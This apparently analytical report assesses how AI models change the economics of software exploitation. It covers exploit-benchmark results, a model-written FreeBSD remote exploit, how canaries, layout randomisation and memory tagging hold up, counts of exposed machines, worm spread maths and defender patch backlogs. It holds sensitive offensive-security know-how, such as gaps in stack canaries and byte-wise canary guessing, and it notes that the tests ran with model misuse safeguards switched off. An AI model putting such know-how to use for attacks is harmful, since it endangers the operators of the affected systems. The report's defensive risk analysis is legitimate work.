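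A remote attacker has all of these problems and fewer ways around them. The attacker can influence the kernel's memory only by sending messages, which arrive mixed with everyone else's traffic. To find where the kernel is in memory, the attacker needs a flaw that makes the server send back some of its own memory. Flaws that only allow writing to memory more often crash the server than produce a useful reply.

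The attacker may also have only one or two attempts. If an exploit works 20% of the time, ten attempts against a service that restarts after each crash give an 89% chance of success. But a failed attack on the kernel takes down the whole machine, and if the administrator investigates after the second crash, the chance is only 36%. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliable exploits are worth more for this reason. An attacker who doesn't care which machine they break into can tolerate more failures by spreading attempts over many targets.

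AI models are also getting better at writing reliable exploits. For one V8 flaw, all the publicly known exploits depended partly on luck, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, co-author of *ExploitBench*, had privately discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with someone who had written an earlier exploit for the flaw, and the two had dismissed it as too complex.

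Web browsers are a special case because a page's JavaScript runs on the visitor's computer, where it can experiment much as a local program can. The attacker needs no account on the computer, but somebody has to open the page. Success against JavaScript engines is therefore fairly weak evidence of likely success against servers, where the attacker can usually only send messages and read the replies.

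### Linux and FreeBSD

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that let an attacker write outside the intended memory. A remote attacker could trigger many of them, but after several thousand scans Mythos Preview had not turned any into a remote exploit. They attribute this to the kernel's layered defences, without singling one out, and report the opposite result for another operating system.

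*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Carlini telling a conference that he had "a number of remotely exploitable heap buffer overflows" in Linux. This is compatible with the April account if he meant flaws that are reachable over the network and look exploitable. The April account is better evidence on this point because it reports what happened when the model tried.

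The same model went from an initial request to a working remote exploit for FreeBSD in several hours without human help. The 17-year-old flaw was in FreeBSD's file-sharing server, which runs inside the kernel. While checking a client's identity, the server copied part of the client's message into a space too small for the longest message it accepted. A long message could therefore overwrite the address the function would return to.

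A canary would normally catch this overflow. But FreeBSD's compiler settings added canaries only to functions that contained arrays of characters, and the programmers had declared this array as integers. FreeBSD also didn't randomise the kernel's location, so the model could find pieces of existing kernel code and reuse them to get around the protection against executing data.

The remaining obstacle was that the server rejected messages without a valid client identifier, and calculating one required information about the machine. But anyone could get most of that information by sending the server a different kind of request, and the model could guess the rest in a few tries.

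This flaw was unusually favourable to an attacker, so it doesn't show that remote flaws in FreeBSD are generally easy to exploit. It does show that knowing which protections an operating system has is not enough to tell whether they cover a particular function. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed the flaw after reading the source code, because they would have assumed that a canary would stop the attack. An automated search can find the few places where the protections are missing by trying every candidate.

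The Linux result may be out of date, because newer models are much better at writing exploits. But the main published tests of those models did not repeat the experiment. OpenAI's October search of the kernel covered only local exploits, and the kernel tasks in ExploitGym start with a program already running on the machine. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control, but that attack also started from an ordinary account. The failure in April is therefore still the most direct public evidence on remote attacks against the Linux kernel, though a newer model might well succeed.

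### Measured success rates

Success rates range from well under 1% to 100%, mostly because the tests give the models different amounts of help.

| Test | Conditions | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147's JavaScript engine | Model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 found; no browser sandbox | Opus 4.6: 2 in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview: 181. Mythos 5.1: 245 of 250 |
| OSS-Fuzz projects | Model has to find its own flaw; success means controlling which instruction runs next | Mythos Preview: 10 on about 7,000 entry points. Mythos 5.1: 17 on about 830 |
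| ExploitBench | Model receives the patch for a V8 flaw; V8's protections on, but no browser sandbox | Mythos Preview: 21 of 41 flaws. Mythos 5.1: 222 of 410 runs. GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| ExploitGym | Model receives an input that triggers the flaw; main protections off; two hours | Mythos Preview: 157 of 898 flaws. GPT-5.5: 120 of 898 |

These tests were run with the developers' safeguards against misuse turned off. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with its default safeguards on and the standard instructions, it made no progress on any exploit.

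The near-perfect Firefox score is the share of attempts that succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes five attempts from each of 50 groups of crashes. The model chooses which of the available crashes to develop, so a few useful flaws could account for most of the successes. Xiao and colleagues counted each Firefox flaw once and found that Mythos Preview could exploit 8 of 18.

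Models that are equally good at finding flaws can differ fourfold in exploiting them. In the OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all found memory errors in 78% to 80% of trials, but Mythos 5.1 took over the program's control flow on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4. These figures aren't comparable with Mythos Preview's ten, because the newer test used only entry points with known crashing inputs.

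Results for GPT-5.5 show a similar gap. In *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it produced a working proof of concept for 58% of 344 flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. On ExploitGym's V8 and kernel flaws, it received a proof of concept at the start but produced an exploit for only 49 of 378, or 13%. The two sets contain different flaws, but the gap is probably too large for that difference to explain all of it.

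#### Where the models stop

In the main version of ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the faulty code for all 41 flaws and triggered 37 of them. It could read or write memory inside V8's sandbox, or had a related primitive, for 35. It got outside the sandbox for 21 and ran its own code for 18. In another version, the harness encouraged the model to keep going, and it succeeded on 16. Cheng and colleagues combine the two versions to report 21 successes.

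The other eight models mostly got no further than V8's sandbox. Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained primitives inside the sandbox for 16 flaws but never escaped it. GPT-5.5 obtained them for 13 and escaped the sandbox for two. Lee and Brumley note that the failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, so a shortage of turns probably wasn't the main reason they failed.

A run of Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average. Three runs on each of 41 flaws would come to about $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws that it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the deployed version of V8. An exploit could therefore cost much less than its reward, even including the failures. However, the model started with the patch and didn't have to find the flaw.

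#### What changes when the protections are on

Wang and colleagues retested each model on the ExploitGym tasks it had solved without the standard protections, this time with them turned on. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks (29%), GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120 (18%) and GPT-5.4 on 3 of its 54 (6%). Four weaker models failed on all 38 tasks they had solved between them.

The protections therefore stopped most exploits, but they stopped a smaller share of the best model's. Their effect also varied with the target:

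| Target | Mythos Preview, protections off | On | GPT-5.5, protections off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |

Mythos Preview's 45 successes are 5% of all 898 flaws. That figure probably underestimates what it could do with the protections on, because Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the tasks it had failed. More time would also help. With the protections off and a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview was still completing new exploits well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after 30 minutes.

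An attacker doesn't have to use a particular flaw. Mythos Preview broke into 226 of the ExploitGym targets in two hours with the protections off. In 69 of those, it used a different flaw from the one it was given, often a more useful one nearby.

In a separate experiment, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory errors in the Linux kernel. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working local exploits for more than half of those, or over 20% of the full list, sometimes with the help of other flaws. The two published exploits need a permission that most hardened machines don't grant, so the success rate on such machines may be lower.

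#### Newer models

Mythos 5.1 wrote full exploits in 54% of its ExploitBench runs, nearly twice Mythos Preview's estimated rate of about 30%. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of 41 flaws (51%), but that figure counts a flaw as exploited if any run succeeded. In the main test, it typically succeeded in two of three runs on each of the 18 flaws it exploited, which suggests the rate of about 30% across all runs. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, is better still at finding flaws.

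GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the benchmark's flaws discussed in its training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorisation could explain part of the drop, but so could the choice of flaws. Epoch AI notes that the original 41 flaws are all known or strongly suspected to permit code execution. A set chosen for severity may include some that don't, in which case no model could score 100%. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in an exploit.

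noze reports that Astra exploited 42.4% of the flaws in ExploitGym, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in Wang and colleagues' test. If about 65% of the flaws are exploitable, Astra exploited roughly two-thirds of those. The two tests may have had different time limits, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

A test on real products gave less extreme results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and some challenges required it to discover a new flaw before exploiting it. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges but only 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, and it solved none of the Elite ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had success rates of 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three levels.

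### Tedious protections and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues argue that AI will weaken protections that work mainly by making exploitation tedious, because models can get through tedious steps quickly at large scale. They expect hard barriers, such as a randomised kernel layout and non-executable data, to remain important.

A canary can be impractical or easy to guess, depending on the circumstances. Trying every value of a 56-bit canary at a million a second would take about 2,300 years, so even a thousandfold increase in speed wouldn't make guessing practical for most attackers. But some servers keep the same canary after a crash. If an attacker can also test it one byte at a time, fewer than 2,000 attempts are enough.

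An attack that has to get past several protections takes far fewer attempts if the attacker can test each one separately. Suppose an exploit needs three correct memory tags, each with 16 possible values. Guessing them takes 48 attempts on average if the attacker can test each tag separately, but 4,096 if all three have to be right at once. An attacker with a private copy of the software can work out most of an exploit one protection at a time, which favours automation. However, the real machine has different secrets, which the attacker can't learn from the copy.

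#### Randomised layout

The evidence suggests that a randomised kernel layout doesn't reliably stop local attacks. In several of the Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview used a second flaw to get past it. Some agents in ExploitGym defeated it with side channels, which reveal secrets through indirect effects such as timing. For a local attacker, the protection mainly adds another flaw or leak to find, and automation makes searching for flaws easier.

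A remote attacker has far fewer ways than a local one to learn a memory address. This fits the contrast between Linux, which randomises its kernel's location, and FreeBSD, which didn't. Randomisation may therefore be close to a hard barrier against network attacks, though not against local ones. But the two systems differ in other ways too, and nobody has published a test that repeats the remote attempts on Linux with only this protection removed.

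#### Sandboxes and virtual machines

The failure of every publicly available model to get past a barrier is weak evidence that the barrier is hard. In May 2026, the publicly available models failed to get past V8's sandbox in a test where Mythos Preview succeeded for about half of the flaws. By September, Astra had a perfect score on the same test.

The browser's outer sandbox can also be escaped. In an expert-led test, Astra used a chain of previously unknown flaws to escape a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

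Separating systems more completely has worked better in at least one case. An AI system from the company Theori took about an hour to find Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that gives any user full control of the machine. The exploit worked on several major versions of Linux and didn't depend on lucky timing. According to Bugcrowd, it did not affect services such as Amazon's Firecracker, which gives each customer's workload its own small virtual machine. Customers there don't share a kernel, so an attacker could take over only their own.

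Escaping from a virtual machine requires a flaw in the software that runs it. Mythos Preview found one but failed to exploit it. Newer models are more capable, so that failure is only weak evidence that virtual machines will continue to stop exploits.

#### Newer hardware protections

The standard protections that Wang and colleagues switched on and off did not include memory tagging or hardware control-flow checks, so ExploitGym does not measure how much these would reduce a model's success.

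Apple tested a combination of memory tagging and other protections for its 2025 iPhones against earlier real-world attacks. It reported that its engineers could not restore the old exploit chains by substituting new flaws. If this is right, finding more flaws of the same kind would not help an attacker much, which makes the protections a hard barrier rather than one that requires only an extra flaw. However, this is Apple's assessment of its own product.

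Independent researchers have used side channels to get around older protections that rely on wrong guesses causing a crash. One such protection, pointer authentication, attaches a cryptographic signature to addresses so that the processor can detect changes. In 2022 a team at MIT found a way to test guesses at the signature on Apple's M1 chip without causing a crash. In 2024 another group learned Arm's memory tags in under four seconds, with a success rate above 95%.

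Both attacks require running code on the victim's processor, which a malicious program or sometimes a web page can do. An attacker who can only send messages to a server will find such a side channel much harder to use. Against that attacker, a random memory tag still has a 15 in 16 chance of exposing a wrong guess.

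## How many reachable computers share an exploitable vulnerability?

An exploit works only against machines that have the flaw and that the attacker can reach. The formula F × r × e × u doesn't include the number of these machines. Better searching and exploit writing increase the number of usable flaws, but not the number of machines that run the flawed software.

### Flaws that work over a network

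Most CVE records with a CVSS score classify the flaw as exploitable over a network. This share overstates how many flaws a stranger can use, because some also require a login or a victim's click.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers a narrower category, remote code execution. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that 50% of the flaws Google judged likely to have been found by AI allow it, compared with 26% of other flaws. Vendors sometimes label a flaw remote code execution even when the victim has to open a malicious file, so the share that let a remote attacker take control without anyone's help is probably smaller.

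This difference is weak evidence that AI is better at finding dangerous flaws. Google thinks the pattern arises largely because researchers point agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning broadly. Agents are also most reliable at confirming memory errors, which often allow code execution.

Google's analysts rate risk separately from CVSS. They rated 58% of the flaws that AI probably found as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. About 3% of each group was rated above medium, in line with the high-risk share of all disclosures in August. AI searches have therefore shifted the mix from low to medium risk without visibly increasing the share of the most dangerous flaws.

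### What makes a machine a target

To be a target for an exploit, a machine must run an affected version of the software with the faulty feature switched on, and an outsider's traffic must be able to reach it. Each condition can greatly reduce the number of targets. In March 2025, attackers were exploiting a PHP flaw that affects only Windows machines. Millions of PHP services are on the internet, but most run on Linux. Censys, a company that maps internet-facing machines, counted 19,439 instances that were still potentially vulnerable. Even that count may be too high, because the flaw also depends on how the web server runs PHP, which can't be determined from a version number.

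A stranger on the internet cannot directly reach most laptops, phones and office computers. A home or office router usually uses network address translation to share one public address among all the devices behind it. When a device contacts a website, the router records which device should get the reply. If an unrequested message arrives, the router has no record of where to send it and drops it, unless the owner has set up a rule for such messages. Firewalls are designed to block unrequested traffic too.

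Some machines, such as web servers, mail servers and the gateways employees use to log in from home, have to accept traffic from strangers to work. According to Mascellino, 14% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2026 were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network.

PHP also runs inside routers, storage devices and many company appliances. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria considers these devices low risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them. But an attacker who breaks into one exposed machine can often reach others behind the same firewall, so a count of exposed machines can greatly understate how many the attacker eventually controls.

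### How scans count exposed machines

IPv4, the older form of internet address, has only about 4.3 billion possible values. ZMap, a free tool that academics released in 2013, can check a single port (a numbered channel for one kind of service) on nearly all of them in under an hour from one machine with a fast connection. Companies such as Shodan and Censys scan continually and offer searchable results. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation sends network owners free reports about their own exposed machines.

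*Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that began in 2015 to make it easier for researchers to study internet devices. Attackers can search the same kind of index for machines that run a given product, so targets are easy to find and the main limit is how many exist.

In *Trust but Verify*, Huang, Griffioen and colleagues (2025) explain how such services decide that a machine is vulnerable. The scanner finds an address that responds, makes a full connection and works out what software is running. It can then read the banner, text in which many programs report their name and version, and look up that version's flaws. Or it can send a harmless request that vulnerable and patched machines answer differently.

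Banners are an unreliable way to identify vulnerable machines. Suppliers often fix an old version of a program without changing its version number, and a banner may not show whether the faulty feature is on. Huang and colleagues sent test requests to 104,930 services listed by Shodan, checking for 37 vulnerabilities. More than 95% of Shodan's banner-based detections were false. For two of the vulnerabilities, Shodan used both banners and test requests, and the two resulting lists had no machine in common.

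At that error rate, fewer than 5,000 of 100,000 machines reported as vulnerable would actually be vulnerable. But the test covered only 20 of the 8,199 vulnerabilities that Shodan tracked by banner, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

Test requests tend to undercount vulnerable machines. Shodan used them for only 38 vulnerabilities. Most of those detections were correct, but Huang and colleagues found many more vulnerable machines with their own requests. When they tested their method on machines with known flaws that they had put on the internet, it raised no false alarms but missed four of the vulnerable machines, about a fifth. In another case, adding one web path to a request revealed 200 more vulnerable machines.

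Other machines don't appear in scans at all:

- Some networks block known scanners. Huang and colleagues tested only services that Shodan had already seen, so their results don't show how many it misses for this reason.
- IPv6, the newer form of address, has far too many values to try. A single standard IPv6 network has 2^64 addresses, which would take ZMap about 400,000 years.
- One address can host hundreds of websites, and a scanner that doesn't know their names may see only one.

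Honeypots have the opposite effect, because they imitate vulnerable machines and add to the count.

The uncertainty is large even for WordPress, the most common software for running websites. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* notes that the vast majority of public WordPress sites don't show both their WordPress and PHP versions. Of the roughly 316,500 that did in 2026, 14% had the latest WordPress and 30% had a current PHP release. Owners who hide version numbers may be more careful about updates, so these percentages could be too low for WordPress sites in general.

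### What worms reveal about the ceiling

A worm is a program that breaks into a machine and uses it to attack others. It tries a real exploit on every address it contacts, so the number of machines it infects is the best evidence of how many reachable machines share a flaw. Researchers can count the infected machines by watching blocks of unused addresses, where almost all messages come from machines that are scanning.

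| Worm | Machines infected | What ended its growth |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | About 359,000 | It ran short of vulnerable machines, then stopped spreading on a preset date |
| Slammer, January 2003 | At least 75,000 | Overloaded links slowed it, then it ran short of vulnerable machines |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000, by Europol's estimate | A researcher triggered a built-in off switch |

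Slammer attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database and MSDE, a smaller version that other companies built into their own products. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, explain that it chose addresses at random. Worms of this kind spread exponentially at first, then slow down as more of their attempts reach machines that are already infected or immune. The logistic model describes this pattern:

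dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the total number the worm can infect, and b is the initial rate at which each infected machine finds new victims. The factor 1 − I/N is the share of vulnerable machines still uninfected. When half the vulnerable machines are infected, each infected machine finds new victims at half the initial rate.

Slammer's numbers doubled every 8.5 seconds, which gives b = ln 2 / 8.5, or about 0.082 per second. Starting from one machine, the time the model needs to infect a share p of the population is

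t = (1/b) × ln((N − 1) × p / (1 − p))

With N = 75,000 and p = 0.9, that is about 165 seconds. The real worm took longer. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

The model assumes that every infected machine can keep scanning at its original speed, but Slammer filled the network links it spread over. It didn't wait for replies, so each machine sent copies as fast as its connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* gives the rate as 280 copies a second for a 1-megabit connection and 28,000 for a 100-megabit one. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds implies an average of about 4,700 a second per machine. At that rate, 75,000 machines would have sent 350 million copies a second, but the measured peak was about 55 million, less than a sixth of that.

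In this model, a worm's speed doesn't affect how many machines it eventually infects. If Slammer had spread twice as fast, it would have reached 90% of its victims in about 82 seconds but still infected only 75,000 machines. Code Red supports this. It took 37 minutes to double, about 260 times as long as Slammer, yet it infected almost five times as many machines because more of them had the flaw it used. The model predicts that Code Red would reach 90% of its 359,000 victims in about 13 hours, which is consistent with the single day the real worm took to infect them.

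The 75,000 is itself a minimum. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003) describes the true number as "probably considerably more".

Speed matters if someone can stop the worm before it runs out of targets. WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered and shut down if it got an answer. A researcher registered the address on the first day, so N was probably higher than the number of infections. Slammer spread too fast for anyone to intervene.

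Rarity used to give software some protection against worms that scan random addresses. A worm that can infect only 750 machines has to try 100 times as many addresses to find each victim as one that can infect 75,000. At Slammer's scanning rate, the number of infected machines would double in about 14 minutes instead of 8.5 seconds. An attacker who starts with a list of vulnerable machines avoids this delay. The scanning services now make such lists easy to compile, so rarity no longer slows an attack much, though it still limits the number of victims.

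### One flaw in a shared component

When many products share a component, one flaw can affect all of them. The largest recent case is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP itself that became public on 21 October 2026 and let a stranger run code on a server. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) estimates that 70% of websites run PHP, and Censys' *PHP2Shell* estimated that millions of internet-facing services were at risk. The exact number is uncertain, partly because some services don't report a version, and Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lets users include or exclude those services.

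*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw hundreds of thousands of exploitation attempts within two hours of the announcement and millions by the next day. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any attempt succeed, and by 26 October CrowdSec still knew of no publicly confirmed break-in.

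Most of these attempts probably could not have worked. CrowdSec counted 1,187 addresses that sent PHP2Shell requests to the servers in its network over five days. The known techniques require several requests to the same server, but half the addresses sent only one request in total, and only 24 sent ten or more to any one server. None of the public exploits worked reliably on a default installation. By contrast, attackers had a reliable exploit for React2Shell, an earlier flaw in a popular framework for building websites, and the number of attacking addresses grew 27-fold between the second and sixth days.

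PHP runs on different processors, under different web servers, with different memory settings and numbers of worker processes. An exploit that depends on the memory layout may work on one combination and crash another. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes how Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, set up decoy servers and recorded 35 successful attacks. The servers all ran one version of PHP under one web server, and Karimi had deliberately chosen a setup favourable to the exploit, with a single worker process. The experiment proves that attackers had a working exploit, but gives little evidence of how many real servers it would work on.

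A particular exploit may work on far fewer machines than have the flaw, and the smaller number is the one that matters to an attacker. But more work on the exploit can close the gap. The chief executive of the security firm Trail of Bits says its unreleased PHP2Shell exploit works on standard production setups with two different web servers and two types of processor. If so, the variety of PHP setups delayed mass attacks and made them take more work, but they remained possible.

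Variety between products is a stronger limit, because an exploit for one product usually doesn't work on another. Suppose a million machines all run the same product, and a serious remote flaw puts all of them at risk once every ten years. If the machines are divided equally among ten unrelated products, each with one such flaw every ten years, attackers get a flaw about once a year but can use it on only 100,000 machines. The average number exposed per year is the same, but the worst case is a tenth as large. An organisation that uses all ten products is worse off, though, because it faces a serious flaw about every year.

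### Many small products

Much of the software on the internet consists of many products with few users each. WordPress, for example, has tens of thousands of plugins, which are add-ons usually made by small companies or individuals. Otto (2026) notes in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* that more than 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities are in plugins.

In six hours, Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a flaw in a file-management plugin with more than 40,000 active installations, and reported it. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would have to trick a logged-in administrator's browser into sending a request.

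The security firm Intruder found a more dangerous flaw through an automated search of the 200 most popular plugins, which its engineer Sam Pizzey describes in TechInformed. A conventional code scanner picked out suspicious code, and a language model investigated it and tried to exploit the flaws. The system found and exploited the flaw without human help. It was in an email plugin with more than 300,000 users and let a remote attacker insert commands into database queries. Another researcher found the same flaw independently, which supports the result. Intruder sells security tools, and the article doesn't give the search's cost or its number of failures.

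Flaws like this one don't depend on memory layout, so an exploit is likely to work on most sites running the same version of the plugin. An attacker may therefore reach more machines through a plugin with 300,000 users than through a memory error in a far more common program.

Cheaper exploits make smaller products worth attacking. Suppose a criminal earns an average of $1 from each reachable machine. If an exploit costs $20,000 to find and write, only products running on more than 20,000 reachable machines are worth attacking. If it costs $2,000, the threshold falls to 2,000 machines.

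This adds many products but relatively few machines. Suppose the most popular plugin has 10 million installations, the next has half as many, the next a third as many, and so on. At the higher price, 500 plugins are worth attacking, with 68 million installations between them. At the lower price, 5,000 are worth attacking, but the additional 4,500 have only about 23 million installations. The attacker has to write ten times as many exploits to reach a third more installations. The gain in machines is smaller still, because many of those installations are on sites that already run one of the more popular plugins.

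Less popular plugins matter more to an attacker who wants to break into one particular site. If the site runs 20 plugins and each has an independent 2% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. This attacker doesn't care that only a few thousand other sites use the same plugin.

A product with few installations can also be valuable to attackers because of what it controls. Attackers have exploited an AI-found flaw in BeyondTrust's software for remote support and privileged access, which companies use to manage other machines. Mascellino reports that one group was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure. Breaking into one such system can give access to many computers that an internet-wide scan would not detect.

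Attackers already appear to be using AI to look for flaws in less common software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that a group with alleged links to China had prompted Google's Gemini model to research flaws in router software and in programs that use the Odette File Transfer Protocol, a specialised standard for exchanging business files. Google's analysts saw the group's requests, but the group may not have found any flaws it could use.

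Exploitation records so far show no surge in attacks on the long tail of vulnerabilities. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that Google counted an average of 18 exploited vulnerabilities a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. That rise is substantial, but tiny next to the 10,740 vulnerabilities disclosed in August alone. Software for building and running AI systems is a new source of flaws, with more than 1,500 disclosed in 2026, but Google has confirmed attacks on only a handful. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that, in a count by the security firm VulnCheck for the first half of the year, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

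These counts probably miss attacks on obscure products more often than attacks on common ones, because fewer people watch for them. They also cover a period when the cheapest capable models had been available for only a few months. Cheap automation has clearly made flaws in obscure products easier to find, but there is little evidence yet that criminals find attacking those products more profitable than attacking widely used ones.

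## Do defenders find and fix the same vulnerabilities first?

Attackers can't exploit a vulnerability if defenders fix it first and the fix is installed on the affected machines. Defenders don't need to find every vulnerability, only those that attackers would otherwise find and use. How much their searching helps therefore depends on how many of the same vulnerabilities both sides find and how long each fix takes.

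### What each side has in its favour

According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, defenders have two structural advantages. They can give agents direct access to their own code, and they can use the strongest models before attackers have anything comparable. Anyone with a copy of a program may find a flaw in it, but only the defenders who maintain it can ship a repair, remove the risky feature or rewrite the code in a safer language. They also know what the program is supposed to do, which helps with login bypasses and other flaws that no automatic check detects.

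Attackers need only one flaw that the defenders missed. If attackers can find ten usable flaws in a product, and defenders have an independent 90% chance of finding and fixing each one, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If defenders have a 99% chance of fixing each flaw, it is about 10%.

This calculation is too pessimistic if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they did before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest with prizes for breaking into widely used software. OpenAI staff had found a Firefox flaw with GPT-5.5, and Mozilla patched it two days before the contest. By OpenAI's account, five of the six Firefox entries were withdrawn because of the patch, and nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit. If so, one fix blocked up to five independent attacks. But a contest probably exaggerates the overlap, because everyone is looking for the quickest way into the same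 program.

### Searching all the time

OSS-Fuzz runs continuously and reports directly to a project's developers, so it can catch a mistake soon after somebody makes it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, tells the vendor about a flaw and commonly allows 90 days for a fix before publishing the details.

AI agents can now do some of the work of finding and fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in V8, and Chrome's developers fixed three of them within days of introducing them. Mozilla built its agents into its existing fuzzing system. Pesoli and colleagues describe how that system generates test cases, merges duplicate findings, tracks each bug and checks the patch before release.

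In 2026 Mozilla, Microsoft and Google's Chrome team used AI to search their own code for vulnerabilities, and Lbath and colleagues report that each shipped fixes at many times its earlier rate. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) has the best before-and-after counts, covering 13 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, that had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. On average, each published about four internally found vulnerabilities a month before it had access and 32 a month afterwards.

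To separate the model's effect from the general rise in disclosures, Mosk compared these organisations with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. From October 2025 to September 2026, total disclosures by the Glasswing group rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more a month for each organisation on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without an account roughly doubled. The same comparison a year earlier, before anyone had the model, showed no effect.

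The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, the Glasswing group's disclosures rose by only about 40%, and that estimate is statistically weaker. It also stops in May because some of those 26 firms may have gained access in June, so it misses part of the rise.

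### Who got there first

Mosk's data also show that attackers are known to have been first for about 1.4% of the 9,246 vulnerabilities that the Glasswing group disclosed between January 2024 and March 2026. By October 2026, there was public evidence that attackers had used 221 of them. In 57% of those cases, or about 126, the attacks had begun by the time of disclosure. These figures exclude attacks that nobody detected.

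Figures that cover only exploited flaws look much worse for defenders. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a mean time-to-exploit of minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch. That average excludes flaws that defenders fixed first and nobody then attacked.

After the Glasswing group gained access to Mythos Preview, the number of its disclosed vulnerabilities that were attacked within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month. The share attacked fell because the group was disclosing many more flaws that attackers were not using. If defenders had been finding and fixing the same flaws before attackers used them, the number of zero-day attacks should have fallen, but Mosk found no decline.

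Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the model's release, so an effect on attackers may still appear. The counts are also small enough that a moderate change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. So far, the evidence shows that defenders found many more flaws, but not that attackers lost the use of any as a result.

The effects on outside researchers were clearer. They had no access to Mythos Preview, and many sell their findings to vendors through reward programmes. After the project began, those who had worked only on the Glasswing group's code reported 57% fewer flaws there, while their findings in other companies' software rose to roughly 2.5 times the earlier level. The decline may partly continue an earlier trend. If attackers shift in the same way, better defences at the largest vendors could lead to more attacks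 on other vendors.

### Where a report waits

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to the flaws its models find in open-source software. These are the totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
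| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The largest backlog is at the first step, human review. Six security firms reproduce candidate vulnerabilities, judge their severity and write the reports, but they had reached only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic calls this review the "rate limiting step", and has sent more than half of its reports without it, some because maintainers asked for the raw findings.

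More than 4,000 confirmed findings had not gone to maintainers through the review process. Some were duplicates or flaws the maintainer was unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many were waiting because of limited capacity.

Another backlog forms after maintainers receive the reports. They had responded to 71% of the reports but patched only 12%, so most of the waiting happens after they respond. The backlog is growing. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Over the next 164 days Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, while maintainers released about three patches a day.

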